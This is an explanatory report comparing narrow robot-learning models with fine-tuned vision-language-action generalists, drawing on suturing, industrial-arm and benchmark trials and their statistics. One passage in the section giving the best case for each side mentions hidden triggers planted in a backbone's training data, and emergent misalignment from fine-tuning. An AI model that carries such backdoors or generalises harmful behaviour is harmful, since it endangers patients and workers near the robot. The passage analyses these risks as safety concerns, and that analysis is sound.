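# Narrow models or fine-tuned generalists for surgical, industrial and vehicle robots

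## The choice between narrow models and fine-tuned generalists

Robots that learn their movements from data are entering surgery, factories and road traffic, and their makers can build them on two kinds of model. A narrow model learns from scratch on data from one task or a small family of tasks. A generalist model (or foundation model) learns first from broad data, such as web text and images or recordings from many robots. Its users then fine-tune it for a particular job by training it further on a smaller dataset.

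In *SutureBot*, Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a narrow model with three fine-tuned generalists on suturing. They recorded 1,890 demonstrations with the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot whose arms a surgeon normally steers from a console. The demonstrations covered three tasks on a practice pad: picking up a needle, driving it through both sides of a wound, and tying the knot. They then trained a compact network, the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), on those recordings and fine-tuned the generalists π0, GR00T N1 and OpenVLA-OFT on the same data. ACT did best, but a hospital would need more than results from a practice pad to choose between the models.

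Four questions bear on the decision. Does broad pretraining make the machine more robust to changes in tissue, light or instruments? Does it bring in behaviour from outside the task, known as behavioural leakage? How does each kind of model affect certification, where a regulator has to approve a machine for a stated use? How much of each kind of model can an outside auditor check?

### Learning from demonstrations

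A policy is the function that turns a robot's observations (camera images, joint positions, often a written instruction) into actions. The usual way to get one is behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through the task many times, and a network learns to predict the person's actions from the robot's observations. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write the loss that training minimises in roughly this form:

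L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, ℓ; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, aₜ for the demonstrator's action at step t, o₁ to oₜ for the observations up to that step, ℓ for the instruction, and E for the average over demonstrations. The loss is low when the policy π gives a high probability to the demonstrator's actions. Narrow and generalist policies mostly train on this objective or a similar one, but they differ in their training data and initial weights.

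The loss scores the policy only in situations that the demonstrator reached. Once the robot runs on its own, its actions determine what it observes next. A small slip can put the arm in a position that no demonstration contains, where the next action is likely to be worse, a problem called compounding error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound: a policy that errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound allows an average of 10 mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. In the paper's remedy, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and these answers are added to the training data. Haworth's group borrowed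 the idea, and 454 of their demonstrations start from a failure and show how to recover.

Robot arms are a hard case for imitation learning because their actions are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that on some tasks, a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in use exceeds its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the task's length. This can happen even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. It is a worst-case result, so it does not mean that any given suture will go wrong. The paper also describes ways to avoid the problem, including policies that output several actions at once and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations.

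That last technique is action chunking. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) introduced ACT, which uses it, in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*. From one observation, the policy predicts the target joint positions for the next k steps, which the robot carries out in sequence. They reasoned that errors have fewer chances to build up because the policy makes k times fewer decisions. Chunks can also reproduce a demonstrator's pauses, which a single-step policy cannot do from the current image alone because the image doesn't show how long the arm has already waited.

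The idea that chunking helps by reducing the number of decisions has not held up well. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunked policies with "delayed" ones, which choose a fresh action at every step but base it on an observation several steps old. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, yet on 90 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark the ordinary policy succeeded 68.9% of the time, the chunked policy 89.2% and the delayed policy 94.0%. The researchers argue that fewer errors have accumulated in an older observation, so it lies closer to the training data. But delay does not explain all of chunking's benefit, because on a simulated tool-hanging task the chunked policy succeeded 75.2% of the time and the delayed policy 51.6%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute that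 gap to an averaging effect, since a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different earlier moments.

Nearly all large robot policies, both narrow and generalist, now use chunks, so chunking does not favour either kind of model. But a robot that finishes a chunk before it looks again cannot react in the meantime, which matters more for soft tissue than for a box on a table.

### Inside a vision-language-action model

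Most current generalist models for robots are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and a text instruction and output motions. One example is π0, from the company Physical Intelligence.

A fine-tuned generalist begins with a backbone, the pretrained network inside the larger model, which often comes from another company. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on images and text from the web. An image encoder converts each camera picture into the same kind of vectors that the network uses for words, which lets the network relate an instruction to a scene. At this stage the model can describe objects such as a needle, but it can't yet control a robot to move them.

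The π0 team then trained the model on about 10,000 hours of their own robot recordings, from 7 robot configurations and 68 tasks, and on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of data from 22 robots. At this stage they wanted varied data more than polished demonstrations. Polished demonstrations contain few mistakes and therefore few recoveries, and a policy trained without examples of recovery has nothing to imitate when something slips.

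The model also needs a way to output actions. RT-2, the first VLA, wrote them as text tokens, with each dimension of the movement divided into bins. According to Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field, this leaves the language model's output stage unchanged but is slow and copes poorly with fast, dexterous work. π0 has a separate "action expert" of 300 million parameters instead, which starts from random weights and produces a chunk of 50 actions by flow matching. The procedure starts from random noise A and repeats one small update ten times:

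A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), o), with δ = 0.1

The network v uses the observation o to set the direction of each update, and after ten updates the noise has become a motion. With this design, π0 can control a robot at up to 50 actions a second. Diffusion, a closely related method, also removes noise in steps.

Fine-tuning is the last stage of training and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset for the target task. It adjusts the existing weights but does not necessarily erase what the model learned in earlier stages, so behavioural leakage is an open question for these models. Some generalists now skip this step. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with about 5 billion parameters that folds laundry and operates an espresso machine without fine-tuning for either task. Its prompts can include pictures of the next subgoal and labels for the desired speed and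 quality.

### The range of designs

Distillation is another option besides ACT and π0, though *SutureBot* did not try it. Engineers train a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". In *Offline Semantic Guidance for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation*, Shi (2026) distilled the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA into a 158-million-parameter student that runs without the teacher and nearly matches it on average.

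| Design | How engineers make it | Example | Language model inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model from scratch | Train on demonstrations of one task | ACT (about 52 million parameters); Diffusion Policy | No |
| Multitask model from scratch | Train one network on many tasks, usually on one type of robot | RT-1 (35 million), about 130,000 episodes | No |
| Generalist from robot data only | Pool data from many robots, then fine-tune | Octo (93 million), 800,000 episodes | No |
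| VLA with a web-trained backbone | Add robot data and an action output to a vision-language model, then fine-tune | π0 (3.3 billion) | Yes |
| VLA with domain post-training | Insert a stage of broad data from one field before fine-tuning | π0 with 20,000 surgical recordings, mostly of gallbladder removal | Yes |
| Distilled student | Train a small model to imitate a large one | Shi's 158-million-parameter student | Not needed at run time |
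| Planner over narrow skills | Let a language model choose the next skill, and let separate policies move the arm | SayCan | In the planner only |

"No" in the last column means that the policy is not built on a large pretrained language or vision-language model. Such a policy may still accept written instructions, as the ACT policy in the suturing trial does. A second network processes images of the scene and sends ACT a short text command for the current step.

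A robot model's breadth is separate from whether it contains a language model. Octo is broad, with training data from 25 robot datasets, but has no vision-language backbone. Kadam and Parsa's survey includes the reverse case, VLA-0, an unmodified 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that writes actions as plain numbers. It has been exposed to a wide range of text and pictures, but its only robot data are demonstrations of the target tasks, about 100 per task on a real arm. The distinction matters for leakage because web text could plausibly bring in harmful instructions or social stereotypes, while pooled robot data would more likely bring in habits of motion from other machines.

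A model's size also doesn't show whether it is narrow. Octo, a generalist, has fewer than twice as many parameters as ACT, a narrow model, and a company with enough data could train a very large network on a single task. Shi's student is hard to classify because it could pass for a narrow model on a data sheet, although its behaviour derives from a web-trained teacher. Distillation can also produce a broader model from narrow ones. *Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets out to merge three frozen specialists into one shared student. An auditor therefore has to ask what a model was trained or distilled from, as well as how large it is.

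### Distribution shift and short trials

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which it is used. The suturing trial tested three such differences separately. All the demonstrations used the same wound, one of six on the practice pad. The team then tested the model on the other five wounds, under a dimmer lamp from the side instead of the endoscope's own light, and with a different pair of instruments. In an operating theatre, several of these conditions would change at once, and there would also be blood and living tissue. Compounding error is also a kind of distribution shift, because the robot's own mistakes lead it into conditions that its training data doesn't cover.

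Generalists are more robust to a particular shift only if their pretraining prepares them for it. Pretraining on web images may prepare a model for new lighting but not for a new needle driver, because those images show many kinds of lighting and comparatively few needle drivers.

Testing such claims on real hardware is slow, and many trials consist of ten attempts per condition, as the suturing trial did. Ten attempts establish less than they seem to. Suppose a robot succeeds in 9 of 10. The exact binomial interval (also known as the Clopper-Pearson interval) collects the true success rates p that are reasonably compatible with that result. At the usual 95% level, its lower end is the p at which 9 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

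10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.555

Its upper end is the p at which 9 or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.997

Nine successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to nearly 100%, 3 in 10 with a rate from 7% to 65%, and 0 in 10 with a rate as high as 31%.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. If one model succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts and another in 7 of 10, two equally good models would split those 16 successes at least that unevenly about 58% of the time by chance. More attempts reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. Even with 90 successes in 100 attempts, the interval runs from 82% to 95%. These calculations also assume that attempts are independent and that test conditions resemble real use, which ten runs on one pad in one laboratory can hardly guarantee. Showing that a machine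 almost never fails takes far more than 100 attempts.

### The best case for each side

The argument for fine-tuning a generalist starts with the scarcity of data for any one task. A narrow model can learn only from what its makers collected, and nobody has millions of recorded sutures. Black and colleagues argue that a generalist can also learn from other tasks, other robots and sources that involve no robot at all, which include scenes, corrections and recoveries that a narrow dataset may lack. They compare this to image recognition, where a model for identifying birds usually works better if it is first trained on varied pictures than if it is trained on birds alone. A web-trained backbone also adds knowledge of objects and language that no demonstration set covers, so staff could redirect the robot in words. If unfamiliar situations cause most serious failures, training on broader data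 is also a safety measure. However, the argument relies on an analogy, and how well it applies to surgery depends on how closely a surgical robot resembles the machines in the pretraining data.

The case for a narrow model is that its makers can list the conditions it has to handle, test across them and keep every training example on file. It also has no training on unrelated tasks that a stray or malicious instruction might trigger. A model like ACT can run on the robot itself. *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026) describes a compressed version running on an entry-level embedded computer, whereas the VLAs in Kadam and Parsa's survey for which hardware is reported need a desktop or data-centre processor for at least part of the work. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) that a robot can also inherit hidden triggers planted in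 its backbone's training data, which roboticists often cannot see. Theirs is a position paper and does not document accidents, but language models have already shown emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour. A network trained only to suture has far fewer other behaviours for such fine-tuning to affect.

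## Head-to-head trials on industrial and general-purpose robot arms

Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of model on ordinary robot arms in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. They did 1,800 runs on real two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation, far more than the suturing trial had. The team works mostly at the Toyota Research Institute and uses "large behavior model" to mean a policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks. The study later appeared in *Science Robotics*.

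### The Toyota trials

The team pretrained a generalist on about 1,695 hours of demonstrations. It recorded about 545 of those hours itself, covering 532 tasks, and took the rest from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection also used to train π0. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of the generalist for each test task. The narrow model for each task had the same network design and learned from the same demonstrations of that task, but was not trained on any other robot tasks.

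Every model in the study, narrow or generalist, took its image encoder from CLIP, a network pretrained on pictures and their captions. The trials therefore measure the value of demonstrations from other robot tasks, but not what web images add. They also don't test a large language backbone like π0's, because these generalists processed instructions with CLIP's small text encoder.

Testers did not know which model was controlling the robot. For each starting arrangement, they matched the objects on the table to a reference image laid over the live camera view, ran the models in random order and reset the scene between runs. Each model had 50 runs per task and condition on real arms and about 200 in simulation. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the real runs and disagreed about success in 2.3% of those. The researchers aimed for tasks hard enough to bring success rates near 50%, so the gaps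 between models matter more than the rates.

Three of the real tasks were also in the pretraining data. For two of them, the preprint gives these success rates:

| Task | Setting | Narrow model | Generalist, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuned generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a kiwi in the centre of the table (49 demonstrations) | Real arm | 44% | 20% | 82% |
| | Real arm, with the simulator's time limit | 20% | 4% | 70% |
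| | Simulation | 13.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Turn a mug right side up (490 demonstrations) | Real arm | 84% | 56% | 88% |
| | Real arm, with the simulator's time limit | 46% | 28% | 50% |
| | Simulation | 37.5% | 48.5% | 46.5% |

In the kiwi task on the real arm, the narrow model succeeded in 22 of 50 trials (95% exact binomial confidence interval 30% to 59%) and the fine-tuned generalist in 41 of 50 (69% to 91%), a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. In the mug task, the generalist succeeded only two more times in 50 than the narrow model, which could easily be luck. The kiwi task had a tenth as many demonstrations, so the results fit the idea that pretraining helps most when task data are scarce, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

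Human testers let a slow robot continue as long as it was making progress, while the simulator stopped every run at a fixed time. A factory cell also works to a fixed cycle, so the figures from the time-limited runs are probably closer to what a manufacturer would see.

Pooled across tasks, the fine-tuned generalists beat the narrow models both in ordinary conditions and under distribution shift, but results varied by task. In simulation, the generalists did significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks, and on 10 of 16 after the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions. The results on real hardware support that pattern less strongly. The generalists won two of three comparisons in ordinary conditions and two of five after the team moved the task to another robot station or added new objects and clutter. The researchers also chose shifts that were easy to set up and avoided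 those that would make most runs fail, so the trials don't show how either kind of model performs under severe change.

Five longer tasks were new to the generalist: clearing a kitchen counter, fitting a rotor to a bicycle wheel, coring and slicing an apple, cleaning a litter box and setting out breakfast on a tray. After fine-tuning, it succeeded significantly more often than the narrow model on two of the five and completed significantly more of the steps on four. The narrow model never finished the breakfast task in 50 attempts. A generalist fine-tuned on 15% of the 229 breakfast demonstrations, or about 34, got further through the task than the narrow model trained on all of them. In their summary of the study, Barreiros and colleagues say the generalist needs three to five times less data to learn a new task.

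That saving would be valuable to a factory that changes products often. A line that repeats one operation for years can collect plenty of demonstrations, so the researchers suggest it may need less pretraining. When task data were scarce, each addition to the pretraining data improved results, with no sign of a plateau. But in a follow-up from the same institute, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, Lin, Arora and colleagues still describe the available robot data as too limited in coverage for these models to generalise well.

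Without fine-tuning, the pretrained generalist did not beat the narrow models overall. It was significantly worse in three of eight comparisons on real hardware and indistinguishable in the other five. In simulation, it won about as many tasks as it lost. The researchers partly blame its difficulty following instructions. After the trials, they also discovered that they had scaled some of the pretraining data with settings from the wrong dataset. In a smaller rerun in simulation, the corrected model performed about the same in ordinary conditions but better under distribution shift, so the published results may understate the generalist's abilities.

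### Wrong tasks and stalled starts

The failed runs offer some evidence on whether pretraining brings in behaviour from outside the task. The team designed one set of simulated breakfast scenes so that different tasks began with similar-looking tables and the robot could know what to do only from the instruction. In runs of the kiwi task and a similar banana task, the narrow models always attempted the right task, though they often missed the object or put it down badly. The unadapted generalist often handled a different object. Fine-tuning reduced this but did not eliminate it.

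This resembles behavioural leakage on a small scale. Moving the wrong fruit is harmless, but the same error might cause harm next to a person or a running machine.

Some generalists also learned to stay still. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned generalist succeeded 33.5% of the time and the narrow model 68.5%. In 89 of its 200 runs, the generalist never left its starting position before time ran out. The likely cause was idle frames at the start of some pretraining demonstrations, where an operator was slow or the recording began before the controls had loaded. The generalist stayed still in these runs even though the team had removed such frames from the fine-tuning data for the simulated tasks.

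When the researchers removed the idle frames from the pretraining data too, the robots started promptly, but the generalist before fine-tuning chose the wrong task more often. They hypothesize that the idle frames had forced the model to rely on the instruction, because the scene alone did not reveal the task at the start of a run. A fault in a fine-tuned robot can therefore come from pretraining recordings of quite different jobs, which the company fine-tuning it may never have seen.

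### Company evidence

Evidence from companies is closer to industrial work, but there is much less of it. Plus One Robotics' *Generalist vs Specialist* describes a simulated test of parcel induction, which means picking up packages and placing them quickly into bins. Two parcels appeared in a pickup zone, and the robot had to move one to a fixed spot. The company collected more than 40,000 demonstrations but discarded about two-thirds of them because the original camera position made the task ambiguous.

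ACT, the narrow model that did best at suturing, was also the most successful at picking parcels. VQ-BeT, another model trained from scratch, performed consistently with a single camera, while Diffusion Policy was slower and less reliable. SmolVLA was the only generalist tested. After fine-tuning, it moved towards the parcels and sometimes lined up with one, but it never completed a pick.

This is weak evidence against generalists. Plus One Robotics published no success rates, and it had not yet tested larger generalists such as π0 and GR00T or run any of the models on real parcels. The roughly 13,000 usable demonstrations are also more than 20 times as many as Barreiros's team had for any of its test tasks, and pretraining should help least when there is that much data. Even so, a model that couldn't complete a single pick after that much training may have been a poor fit for the set-up.

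Other companies favour generalists. Boston Dynamics, which uses the Toyota data in training its Atlas humanoid, says evidence is steadily accumulating that broadly trained policies generalise and recover better than specialists. It also has a practical reason to prefer generalists, since it can share an improvement across tasks and machines. Generalist AI pretrained its model GEN-1 on half a million hours of physical interaction data and reports 99% success, against 64% for a comparison model. The gap measures the value of pretraining only if the comparison model had no pretraining and learned from the same demonstrations. If that model was an earlier generalist, the figures show progress between generations but not whether general models outperform narrow ones.

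### How much fine-tuned generalists differ

Buyers who settle on a generalist still have to choose one, and the choice can matter a great deal. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, fine-tuned five VLAs for 20 tasks, five on each of four robots. Every model learned from the same 100 demonstrations per task and then had 25 attempts. These were the average success rates:

| Model | SO-101 (low-cost arm) | Franka (research arm) | Bimanual YAM (two arms) | Unitree G1 (humanoid) |
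|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

Results on single tasks varied even more. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in its holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but put the marker away 22 times. Some failures were near misses. MolmoAct2 got a laptop lid almost closed in 24 of 25 attempts but fully closed it in only 7.

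Nguyen and colleagues also ran 5,699 paired comparisons without task-specific fine-tuning, on tasks that local testers made up in offices, homes, factories and other places. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs in those comparisons but first after fine-tuning. The two tests used different tasks and different starting versions of the models, so the reversal doesn't prove that fine-tuning changed the order. Still, a manufacturer would be unwise to pick a model for one job based on its ranking on others.

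In the tests without fine-tuning, no system succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any task category. General AI models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with the specialised VLAs in these tests, which suggests that robot pretraining alone does not yet give a large advantage on unfamiliar tasks. RoboColosseum included no narrow models, so it can't show whether ACT would have done better with the same 100 demonstrations, or whether any model could have learned the humanoid tasks from so few.

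### Turning generalists into fast specialists

A company can also use a generalist to help train a small model, which then improves through practice. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a real Franka arm with two tasks, fitting a peg into a hole and stacking cups. The compact policy first imitates successful runs, which can come from a generalist. It then improves through reinforcement learning, using the results of its own attempts. It had up to 300 practice attempts per task.

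Knowing only whether an attempt succeeded gives a robot little guidance about which movement to change. Rewarding visible progress can mislead it, because pushing a misaligned connector towards its socket looks like progress but makes a jam more likely. The researchers therefore trained a separate evaluator to estimate both progress and the risk of eventual failure. In slightly simplified notation, the reward for each stretch of movement is:

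r = η·d·(2y − 1) − ρ·t − β·f + α·[(1 − d)·g·p′ − p]

Here d is 1 if the attempt has just ended and 0 otherwise, y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and t is the time the movement took. The evaluator estimates f, the risk of failure, and p and p′, the progress before and after the movement. The factor g discounts later progress, and the remaining Greek letters set the weight of each term. After training, engineers remove the generalist and the evaluator, and only the compact policy runs on the robot.

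That policy succeeded 92% of the time on average, compared with 80% for a fine-tuned π0.5 and 45% for the original π0.5. Its 95th-percentile response time was about 22 milliseconds, compared with 94 for π0.5. Without the penalty for predicted failure, its success rate fell to 85%.

The compact policy's advantage came from reinforcement learning rather than its small size. After imitation alone, it succeeded only 34% of the time. In this comparison, π0.5 received only further supervised training on successful runs, so a generalist also trained with reinforcement learning might have caught up. Tan and colleagues note that π0.7, its successor, has matched specialised reinforcement-learning policies on some tasks. They also trained each policy only once, and another training run could give different numbers.

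Practice can improve a generalist on many tasks at once. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) had a generalist attempt a range of training tasks, updated it on the pooled results and repeated the cycle. They compared three main ways of using this experience:

- Filtered fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate its own successful runs.
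- Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged and trains a critic, a network that estimates the future reward Q(s, a, c) of taking action a in situation s on task c. The policy proposes N actions, and the robot carries out the one with the highest Q.
- Off-policy generative policy optimisation (OGPO) also trains a critic, but then adjusts the policy itself to produce actions that the critic rates highly.

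All three methods somewhat improved performance on tasks outside the training set, provided the training tasks required sufficiently different kinds of solution and the new tasks were related to them. The two methods with a critic generalized more broadly than filtered fine-tuning, and OGPO did best.

This could make practice much cheaper for a company with many similar jobs, because it would not have to pay for practice on each one separately. But it also makes it harder to limit an update's effects to the jobs it was meant for. If practice on one set of jobs changes how a robot does others, its maker has to retest those too, even when the average effect is an improvement.

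### Failures, damage and production rates

None of these trials shows how often either kind of model would hurt someone or damage something. Barreiros's team told testers to stop a run if the robot succeeded, got stuck or behaved dangerously. But the study's public data deposit, *A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2026), has columns for success and progress and none for why a run ended. In RoboColosseum, testers could stop a run that risked damage, which then counted as an ordinary failure with no progress. The team did report abandoning two evaluations for safety reasons, LingBot-VLA v2 on a drawer after one attempt and GR00T N1.7 on a microwave after nine.

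A robot with a higher success rate can therefore be more dangerous. A model that gently misses 10 parcels in 100 may be preferable to one that misses only 5 but hits the conveyor each time it fails. Machinery standards set reliability levels for safety functions such as protective stops, and a policy's success rate at a task cannot substitute for them.

The failure rates are also very high for production. A cell that repeats one task every minute through an eight-hour shift makes 480 attempts. At the 92% success rate of the best FIERCE policy, it would fail about 38 times, or roughly once every 12 minutes. At 99.9%, it would fail about once every two shifts. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a company would need about 3,000 consecutive runs without a failure, well over the 1,800 real runs in the whole Toyota study.

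## Head-to-head trials in robotic suturing

Unlike the arms that most generalists learn on, surgical robots use cable-driven instruments, rely on an endoscope for their view, and handle material that stretches and tears. Two linked studies, about six months apart, used the same suturing task to test whether pretraining still helps on these robots. A narrow model performed best in the first study, and a generalist with extra surgical training performed best in the second. Johns Hopkins University and NVIDIA, which makes the GR00T models, took part in both.

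### The SutureBot results

In the first study, *SutureBot*, Haworth and colleagues had each model attempt ten full sutures. Someone first marked on the endoscope image where the needle should enter and leave the pad. If the robot failed at a subtask, a person reset the scene so it could attempt the next one. The subtask scores therefore include attempts the robot would not have reached on its own, and only the last column counts sutures completed without help.

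| Model | Needle pickup | Needle throw | Pull-through | Knot | Whole suture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT (narrow) | 9/10 | 8/10 | 4/10 | 9/10 | 3/10 |
| π0 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 3/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| GR00T N1 | 1/10 | 2/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| π0 without robot pretraining | 6/10 | 2/10 | 2/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| π0 with gallbladder post-training | 4/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 | 5/10 | 0/10 |

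A throw drives the needle through both sides of the wound, and the pull-through draws the needle and thread clear of it. ACT was faster than π0, averaging 182 seconds per suture compared with 348, with failed tasks counted at their time limit. It was also more accurate, inserting the needle an average of 1.5 mm from the target, compared with 1.9 mm for π0.

ACT's lead over GR00T N1 and OpenVLA-OFT is far too large to be luck, but its lead over π0 is less certain. Across the four subtasks, ACT succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts and π0 in 21 of 40. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability (p) of a gap at least this wide if two models are equally good. Because they ran three comparisons, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by three to get 0.0167. They reported p = 0.018 for ACT against π0, just above that threshold. The same one-tailed test on the published totals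 gives about 0.031, which is further above it. On whole sutures, ACT succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and π0 in none of 10, which gives a two-sided p of 0.21.

Haworth's group think ACT did well partly because the dataset was small and uniform, which may suit a small network. They also point out that the da Vinci Research Kit has little in common with the robots in π0's pretraining. Similarity to the pretraining robots could also explain why π0 beat GR00T N1, since π0's pretraining emphasised two-armed robots and GR00T N1's emphasised humanoids.

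The last two rows of the table show a more direct test of pretraining. A version of π0 that skipped the robot pretraining and started from PaliGemma, its web-trained backbone, completed 11 of 40 subtasks, compared with 21 for the ordinary π0. That is a drop of nearly half, though the paper calls it small, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 4% of the time. Robot pretraining therefore probably helped, but not enough to match ACT. Every version of π0 kept its web-trained backbone, so the experiment can't show what the web data contributed.

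The other version was post-trained on about 20,000 surgical recordings, mostly of gallbladder removal, before being fine-tuned on the suturing data. It needed fewer fine-tuning steps than the ordinary π0 but completed only 13 subtasks. Gallbladder removal involves clipping and cutting, so these recordings may have provided little training in handling needles and tying knots.

### New wounds, lighting and instruments

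The researchers then changed one condition at a time for the two best models. These are the subtasks completed out of 40:

| Model | Training conditions | New wounds | Different lighting | Different instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 30 | 18 | 19 | 13 |
| π0 | 21 | 19 | 7 | 9 |

On new wounds, π0 had almost as many successes as before, while ACT had 12 fewer, which left the two level. This was the only condition in which the generalist's performance dropped less than ACT's. π0's knot-tying score rose from 4 in 10 to 8 in 10, but results from ten attempts can vary widely.

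When the lighting changed, π0's score fell to a third of its earlier level, and it never picked up the needle. This is surprising, because lighting had seemed like the change for which web pretraining would best prepare a model. One possible reason is that the team updated all of π0's weights during fine-tuning, which could have overwritten some of what its image encoder had learned. Neither model completed a whole suture under any of the changed conditions.

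### Surgical post-training and GR00T-H

In *Open-H-Embodiment*, Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) blamed the generalists' poor results on a lack of surgical data. They pooled 780 hours of video paired with robot movement data from 20 robot platforms and more than 50 institutions, compared with about 6 hours in *SutureBot*. Nearly two-thirds of the pooled data shows operations on patients, almost all performed with CMR Surgical's Versius robot.

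The team made GR00T-H by further training GR00T N1.6, a vision-language-action model with 3 billion parameters, on 601 hours of the real surgical recordings. They capped the Versius data at a fifth of the training steps so that it wouldn't dominate. They also gave each robot configuration its own output layer, because cables stretch and wear differently even on two machines of the same type. For the suturing test, they froze the vision-language backbone and fine-tuned only the parts that produce actions.

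GR00T-H, its base model GR00T N1.6 and ACT each made 20 attempts at the suturing task. The team tested all three with the same placement of robot, pad and needle before changing the arrangement. A fourth model, LingBot-VA, predicts future video frames as well as actions and was post-trained on 50 hours of surgical data. The team tested it in a separate session, where they tried to reproduce the same variety of arrangements. This time, they ended an attempt after a failure instead of resetting the scene.

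GR00T-H completed the needle pickup and handover in all 20 attempts, the throw in 12, and the full suture in 5. ACT and GR00T N1.6 each completed the throw 4 times, and LingBot-VA completed it once, but none of these three finished a suture.

The researchers also scored the subtasks separately, with all the fine-tuning data and with a third of it. In another test, they combined an unfamiliar wound with different lighting. The averages were:

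| Model | A third of the data | All the data | New wound and lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 47% | 50% | 5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 20% | 37% | 30% |
| GR00T-H | 47% | 73% | 54% |

The base model, GR00T N1.6, did worse than ACT in familiar conditions but much better in unfamiliar ones, where ACT succeeded only in picking up and handing over the needle. Barreiros's team found a similar but weaker effect on ordinary robot arms, where pretraining helped more after conditions changed than before.

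### Weighing the second trial

The headline result rests on five sutures. If GR00T-H and ACT were equally good, the five successes would fall at random among their 40 attempts. The probability that all five would land in GR00T-H's 20 is:

C(20, 5) / C(40, 5) = 15,504 / 658,008 ≈ 0.024

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Counting the equally lopsided result in ACT's favour doubles the figure to 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. But the study compared GR00T-H with three other models, which all scored 0 in 20. The Holm-Bonferroni correction, which the team applied to its other experiments, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons. That gives 0.14 for each of the three, or 0.094 if LingBot-VA is left out, and neither is significant.

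A paired test fits the design better, because GR00T-H and ACT faced identical arrangements. The test counts only the five arrangements on which their results differed, and GR00T-H won all five. If each were equally likely to win, one of them would win all five 6.25% of the time, so the result misses the significance threshold even before correction. The evidence is slightly firmer for the throw, where 12 in 20 against 4 in 20 gives p = 0.022, or 0.045 after correction, though it is easy to find a favourable stage after seeing the results.

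The average success rate of 73%, against ACT's 50% with all the data, is also less decisive than it looks. With 10 trials per subtask, these rates correspond to about 22 and 15 successes in 30, and two equally good models would differ by that much about 11% of the time.

However, the gap under changed conditions, 54% against 5%, is too large to be a fluke at any reasonable number of trials. The number of trials does affect the comparison with the base model, 54% against 30%, and the paper reports it inconsistently. Its text gives 10 trials per subtask, while the caption to its chart gives 20. The p-value is about 0.12 with 10 trials and about 0.02 with 20. The caption is probably right, because the base model's score on knot tying works out at 45%, which is 9 in 20 but is impossible with 10 trials.

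Nelson and colleagues also overstate the earlier study when they write that ACT significantly outperformed every generalist in it. By Haworth's test, ACT did not significantly outperform π0, the strongest generalist in that trial. The second trial did not include π0.

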